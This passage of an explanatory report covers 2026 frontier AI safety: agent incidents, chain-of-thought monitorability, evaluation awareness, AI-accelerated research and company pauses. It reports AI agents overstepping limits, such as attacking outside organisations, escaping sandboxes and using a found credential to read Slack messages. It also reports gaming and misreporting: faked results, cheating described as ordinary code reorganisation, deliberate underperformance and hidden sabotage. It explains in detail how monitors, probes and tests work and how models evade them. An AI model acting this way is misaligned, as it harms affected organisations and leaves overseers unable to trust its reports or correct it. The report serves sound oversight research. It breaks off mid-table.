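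It is also hard to decide what to count. The July attack was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached outside organisations. METR had documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but its count included cases in which agents faked results or acted against a user's intentions. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though, as IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

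Mills's figure is far larger. Her sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and some cases in which testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Mills reports that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour would produce a large count.

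The only precise rate she gives is that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tasks so that the model could not complete them without escaping, and most ordinary work gives an agent no such incentive. Multiplying 1.5% by the number of times people use Claude would therefore produce a meaningless total.

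Even so, tens of thousands of cases less serious than the Hugging Face attack would suggest that overstepping is not unusual, though most of them may be trivial. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that they regarded the attack itself as a one-off, the product of unusual tests on an unreleased model. Other executives and researchers had little confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because capable agents find routes that no person thought to block.

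### How hard people looked, and what they disclosed

Much of the rise in reported incidents during 2026 could come from better searching. After the July attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past model runs and improved its methods for recognising the behaviour it had missed. AISI is auditing its old tests for the same reason. These searches find incidents that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier. Without an equally thorough search of 2025's records, comparing the two years would probably exaggerate the increase.

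The number of publicly known incidents also depends on disclosure rules. California alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, although it had told the state of more than 80. If the company published the rest, the public total would roughly triple without any new incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that in September OpenAI adopted a policy of leaning towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", so it may already be moving towards fuller disclosure.

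Counting incidents by announcement date can also create a false trend. Reuters notes that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic's first announcement, for example, came in July and concerned a breach from April. Counting by date of occurrence would avoid this problem, but it would make the most recent months look safer than they were, because many of their incidents would not yet be public.

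Other pressures reduce the number of incidents reported. A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to disclose. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. A low count may therefore reflect good control, weak monitoring or a failure to disclose, and the companies that report most openly can look the most dangerous.

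People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November, disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American air traffic. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, though he was 98% certain that the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports the explanations that emerged: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the aviation agency.

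## Whether developers can still tell what their models are doing

Incident counts and most safeguards depend on people noticing when an agent goes wrong, so control can weaken even if a developer removes no safeguards. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an agent's unauthorised actions in time to block them. If a new model attempts just as many but the monitor catches only 60%, four times as many succeed.

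Developers find out what a model is doing mainly by reading its chain of thought and by testing it. Reading the chain of thought works only while the model writes its reasoning down and the text reflects what drives its behaviour. Tests are reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises them. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra give reason to doubt each condition.

### How monitorability is scored

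Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, set out the tests that OpenAI uses. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers compare the monitor's verdicts with the truth and calculate

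g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging every run would catch all the cheating but score zero, and flipping a coin would score about 0.25.

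The questions are of three kinds:

- The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The researchers measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to detect it.

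A monitor may see a model's chain of thought, its actions, or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions alone. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

A score depends on both the monitor and the model, so a developer could raise it by switching to a better monitor. The score also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although misbehaviour is rare in real use. The monitor in the example would raise 100,000 false alarms in a million honest runs. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), which lets other developers report the same measure.

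### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, lists lower monitorability among the most important things to know about the model. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything also did worse.

The main reason is that Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, Astra's were nearly as informative as Sol's. But at the same effort setting, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and at medium effort Astra scored lower on almost every test.

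In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one, a patient's opinion included in health questions shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its chain of thought on apparently independent grounds. In the other, when Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly said that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

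Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though this is not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also tested what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. It completed many more tasks this way than its predecessors, and tests by AISI suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to customers, but the result matters because if a model can plan a harmful act without writing anything down, a monitor can judge only its actions.

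A third measure, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lower case. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is roughly a piece of a word), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

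Six months earlier, OpenAI had presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as good news. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% for controllability on longer chains of thought, and most models in an accompanying study scored below 10%. Reinforcement learning made the models in that study much worse at controlling their reasoning, but it made Astra better, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

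The company then tested whether Astra could use such abilities against its monitors by telling it to carry out and conceal sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a monitor that had access to everything and was set up to miss as little as possible. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses was less reliable, and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that summons the security team. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without a specialised monitor detecting it.

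These results measure what Astra can do when OpenAI tells it to evade, and give little evidence of how often it would try. But in one test, just mentioning a monitor led Astra to shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If that is right, a harmful task that requires a lot of written reasoning should still be hard to conceal. Mills's unnamed sources made a stronger claim, that unreleased models write "cover story" reasoning, and none of these measurements tests it.

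### Why models are writing less of their reasoning

In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It assessed monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model performs without writing its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

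The finding about pretraining is the most troubling, because pretraining is one of the main ways developers improve their models. A developer could avoid a training method that damaged the chain of thought, but it can hardly avoid making models better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the study's authors, expects the deterioration to continue. In a later post for OpenAI, he proposed that developers stop at an agreed limit until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

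OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A model may be able to write about sunlight while answering an easy question but still need to write out the steps of a complicated plan.

Astra's architecture has caused a separate argument. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more calculation before it writes each word. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This is consistent with the November study, which linked architecture to how much a model can do without writing. Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about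 Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not.

Developers can regain some ability to monitor their models by using smaller ones that reason at greater length. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning, but needed more computing power to do so. A company serving millions of requests therefore has a commercial reason to choose the larger model, which is harder to monitor.

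### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The main precaution is not to grade the chain of thought during training. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that a model rewarded only for results has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. A grader that penalised suspicious sentences would create that incentive, because the model could score better by dropping the sentences and keeping the plan. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable.

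*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that Pachocki co-wrote, called this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile. It asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability and to report on it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now calls for such reports to be filed with the EU's AI Office.

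OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant, despite its policy against doing so. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It has kept the policy because it still expects that enough of this training pressure would damage monitorability. The episode suggests that a small amount of grading is not disastrous, but it doesn't show how much grading would be.

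Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning removes one cause of concealment, but it can't stop the model from needing fewer words to reason. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model still gained far more control over it. Pachocki adds that the boundary between reasoning and other output is blurring. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions.

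### When the written reasoning misleads

A long and readable chain of thought may still leave out what influenced the model's answer. In April 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 test questions with hints about the answer, then checked whether the models mentioned a hint when it changed their answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek in 39%. When Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often invented justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

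These percentages may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A monitor looking for a dangerous plan may not need a full account of what influenced the model, as long as the plan appears in the written reasoning.

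Britain's AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. This is the opposite of the usual finding that seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor.

The monitor may have missed more violations because the reasoning offered plausible excuses for them. Exame notes that OpenAI has not said why the monitor got worse or how many records AISI compared. The figures cover only missed violations, and the reasoning might also have reduced false alarms. The true positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49, so the true negative rate would have had to rise by about 65% to keep g-mean², the product of the two rates, unchanged. That is possible only if the monitor had originally been wrongly flagging about 40% or more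 of honest runs. Otherwise, its overall score fell too.

The monitor also came from the same family as the model it was checking, and related models may have the same blind spots. A monitor from another company might have missed different violations. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

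### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test. The table shows results from 2026.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
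| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same simulated work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| One specific OpenAI test, November | Six models | 57% to 83.7% |
| Real use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, November | Six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Training can raise these rates. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In Astra's training, OpenAI saw only a slight increase in the broader category of reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, and the amount varied with the training data.

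Awareness is a problem only if it changes behaviour. If a is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, the rate of misbehaviour that researchers observe is

m = a × m_aware + (1 − a) × m_unaware

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the researchers' runs, they will measure a misbehavior rate of 5%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real use, it will misbehave 9.5% of the time there, nearly twice the measured rate.

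In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo decided that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra showed high awareness of being tested.

Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model might do something in a simulation that it would not do to real people. When Astra attacked outside software in AISI's simulations, it often considered whether the environment was real and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. AISI does not yet know whether this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, its behaviour would be less alarming. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly said that parts of the real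 world were simulated and then exceeded their instructions.

In the same tests, Astra's behaviour depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When they didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Real users, however, often give unclear instructions.

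A model can recognise a test without writing that it suspects one, so written suspicion is an imperfect measure of awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning about being tested may not always appear legibly in the chain of thought. If models write out less of their reasoning, measured awareness could fall while real awareness rises, and researchers would lose their best way of telling which test results to distrust.

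### From tests to real use

Developers can make a test less obvious by building it from real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and kept the earlier part of each conversation. It then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, so neither Astra nor Sol could affect the real systems.

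The simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI gave a judge model pairs containing one real and one simulated version of a conversation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Excluding cases where either model said it suspected a test, the fall was about 57%, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. In one flagged case, Astra found a secret credential while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

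OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation from the models' chains of thought, and its other tests had found Astra's less revealing than Sol's. A drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour if the monitor also catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that it caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. The true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. The real difference in detection may be much smaller, and Astra also did better in tests that judged only its actions.

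The simulation also reflects coding inside OpenAI, and the company says it is more useful for judging internal risk than for predicting what customers will see. Real use can reveal problems that no test covered, as OpenAI learned when its earlier tests missed the long-running model's failures.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model stops writing its reasoning down, developers can try to read the calculations inside it. The simplest tool is an activation probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers collect examples with and without some behaviour, record the model's internal state as a list of numbers h, and fit weights w and a constant b. A common form of the probe then estimates

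P(behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

A probe can examine a model even when the model writes nothing, and it takes little enough computation to run on much of the model's activity. But it can detect only patterns that researchers have trained it to recognise. A probe trained on examples of cheating on code might miss a model deliberately doing poor safety research. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as discussion of rules.

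OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before people respond. Business Today reports that the reviewing models examine both reasoning and tool use. The quick alerts in the Hugging Face replay and the September escape are therefore evidence for the combined system, but they don't show what the probes would have caught alone or whether probes could replace reading the chain of thought. If the later layers looked only at activity the probes had flagged, the system would miss whatever the probes missed.

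Pachocki hopes to combine probes with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. He expects general progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical analysis of OpenAI's tests, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably become inadequate for the purposes developers use it for. Nobody has yet shown that internal monitoring will be ready to replace it by then.

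### Judging actions and repairing the reasoning

Other audits avoid the problem by looking at what a model does. OpenAI took very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. A grader doesn't need to read the model's reasoning to tell whether it attacked that target. Astra never did, but the test covers only two kinds of planted target, and a model may avoid one because it recognises the trap.

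Monitoring a model's actions works best when the harm is obvious. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive acts would be incriminating enough for a monitor to catch without reading the model's chain of thought. Subtle sabotage is harder to detect. If a model does poor AI safety research, its actions may look the same whether it could not do better or chose not to.

A further possibility is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. They use mutual information, which in its general form is

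I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the chain of thought C. If a model's answers are safe half the time and unsafe half the time, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals which kind of answer is coming provides the whole bit, and irrelevant reasoning provides none.

Because this method needs no monitor during training, it doesn't directly reward a model for fooling one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor by compressing it, training the model against a monitor, and training it on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered to make them harder to monitor.

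This is the best evidence so far that developers could reverse some of the decline. But the three degraded models were built for the experiment, whereas Astra's reasoning deteriorated for reasons OpenAI doesn't fully understand. A reader who can predict a model's answer may also be unable to explain it. In OpenAI's health test, a reader could have predicted Astra's answer from its reasoning without knowing that the patient's opinion had influenced it.

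## Whether safety work and oversight can keep pace with faster AI development

Even if developers find a good replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, they will have to use it on stronger models than they had when they began the work. How much stronger depends on how long the work takes and how quickly models improve.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build and test, and time horizons double every D months. By the time the safeguard is ready, horizons have grown by a factor of

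2^(L/D)

If the doubling time D is four months, close to several estimates made in 2026, a safeguard that takes a year to develop will be ready when time horizons are 2³ = 8 times as long as when work on it began. If D is seven months, nearer the average since 2019, they will be about 3.3 times as long. Finishing the safeguard in six months would reduce these factors to about 2.8 and 1.8.

A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. Suppose METR's curve applies to an attack that would take a skilled person 100 hours. With the invented β of 0.6 from the earlier example, lengthening a model's 50% horizon eightfold, from 12 hours to 96, raises its chance of success from 22% to 49%, slightly more than double. With a steeper curve, where β is 2, the chance rises from 1.4% to 48%, about 34 times as high. The danger also depends on what the model can access and whether it attempts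 the attack.

Some safeguards go out of date faster than others. If agents' sessions become eight times as long, a reviewer has about eight times as much to read. Cutting an agent off from the network takes no more effort for a long task than for a short one, though an agent that is better at hacking may get around the barrier. Developers can start work on a safeguard before they need it, so faster development is most worrying for a company that waits for a problem to appear.

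### How much AI speeds up AI research

The doubling time may be getting shorter, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure does not measure speed, and a model could lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster if something else was holding it up.

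Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its research. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up the work considerably, but by less than double. A private version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

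METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

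METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Jakub Pachocki gives a different account of OpenAI, where pretraining also improved steeply in 2026. He attributes most of that improvement to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The two companies may really differ, but they also measured different things.

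Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be too high. But it could be compatible with a twofold acceleration because of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall acceleration is

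S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s at 12, S reaches 2 when f is about 0.55, so staff could be 12 times as fast at about 55% of the work while the company moves only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic. Removing people from the review would speed up the company but reduce its oversight.

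Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, letting the public verify the pace of AI development conflicts with slowing it down.

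### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research can speed up once without continuing to speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In a simplified form of their model, that requires

r × a × b > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, a is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index, and b is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. They take b to be about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.

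If each extra point made research 15% more productive, the 0.065 points would raise productivity by about 1%. That would lead to roughly another 1% improvement in algorithms, and the process would keep going. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, so each 1% improvement produces only about another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on.

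A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If outside inputs grow steadily, the feedback multiplies the long-run rate of improvement by 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the doubling METR found could have come from a loop that cannot sustain itself. But if the effect rose from 9% to 12%, the multiplier would double to 5. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

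The 9% comes partly from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and the model may leave out important limits. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the paper cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A shortage of chips could therefore slow research even if AI produced endless good ideas. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

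### Whether safety research speeds up too

Faster AI research would matter less if AI sped up safety research as much. The best evidence that AI might help safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In their study, teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to correct one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

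Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results before they tried again, and they continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours. The rules forbade them to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

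The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if its result on even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

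For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were often far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The comparison favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results, while the people could not revise their ideas. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so agents' ideas could be useful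 even if they were slightly worse.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger successor. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

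The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor caught the cheating afterwards, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that hid its cheating better could make a safety method look more effective than it was, and the developer might then rely on that method.

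People already knew how to measure every fault in the study. The agents did not have to discover an unknown danger, judge research that has no clear score, or deal with behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models better at hacking and programming.

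Slow feedback may be the hardest of these problems to avoid. An agent can complete at most 48 half-hour training runs in a day, but if a fault appears only after a model has worked for three days, it can complete only about ten trials in a month. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Pachocki similarly wrote in an essay of 22 November that AI would contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but that progress there was unlikely to be fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. He thinks AI could produce a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He offers no measurements of how fast safety work or pretraining is progressing to support this forecast. But pretraining researchers can quickly see whether a change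 makes a model better at predicting text, while safety researchers have no equally simple test of whether a model is trustworthy.

### Company pauses and withheld releases

Developers can also give safety work more time by slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, in different ways and for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it delayed or stopped | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
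| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments | Its models had breached three organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had got around network restrictions |
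| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests had found it exceeding its authority |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided to halt GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

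Unlike the others, Anthropic's November decision concerned a model that did not yet exist. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

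The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. If a company trained a new model every six weeks and could do nothing towards the next one during the wait, each cycle would take eight weeks and progress would slow by a quarter. The real effect should be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would more than double the six-week cycle.

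Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pretraining delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date, they will not see when pretraining begins, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so part of the November announcement was not new. The blog concedes that the filing also supports Anthropic's account, because misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risk.

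The delay may be a modest sacrifice, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and still had new products to sell. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei, however, calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

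In November, Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for its rivals, which went further than its written policy required. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will train and release models, committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The November delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but it was voluntary, so the company could choose differently next time, and its policy now gives outsiders less to hold it to.

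### What governments can require

Rules could make pauses less dependent on a company's goodwill. The table lists the main rules that apply, or soon will, to frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

| Measure | In effect from | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
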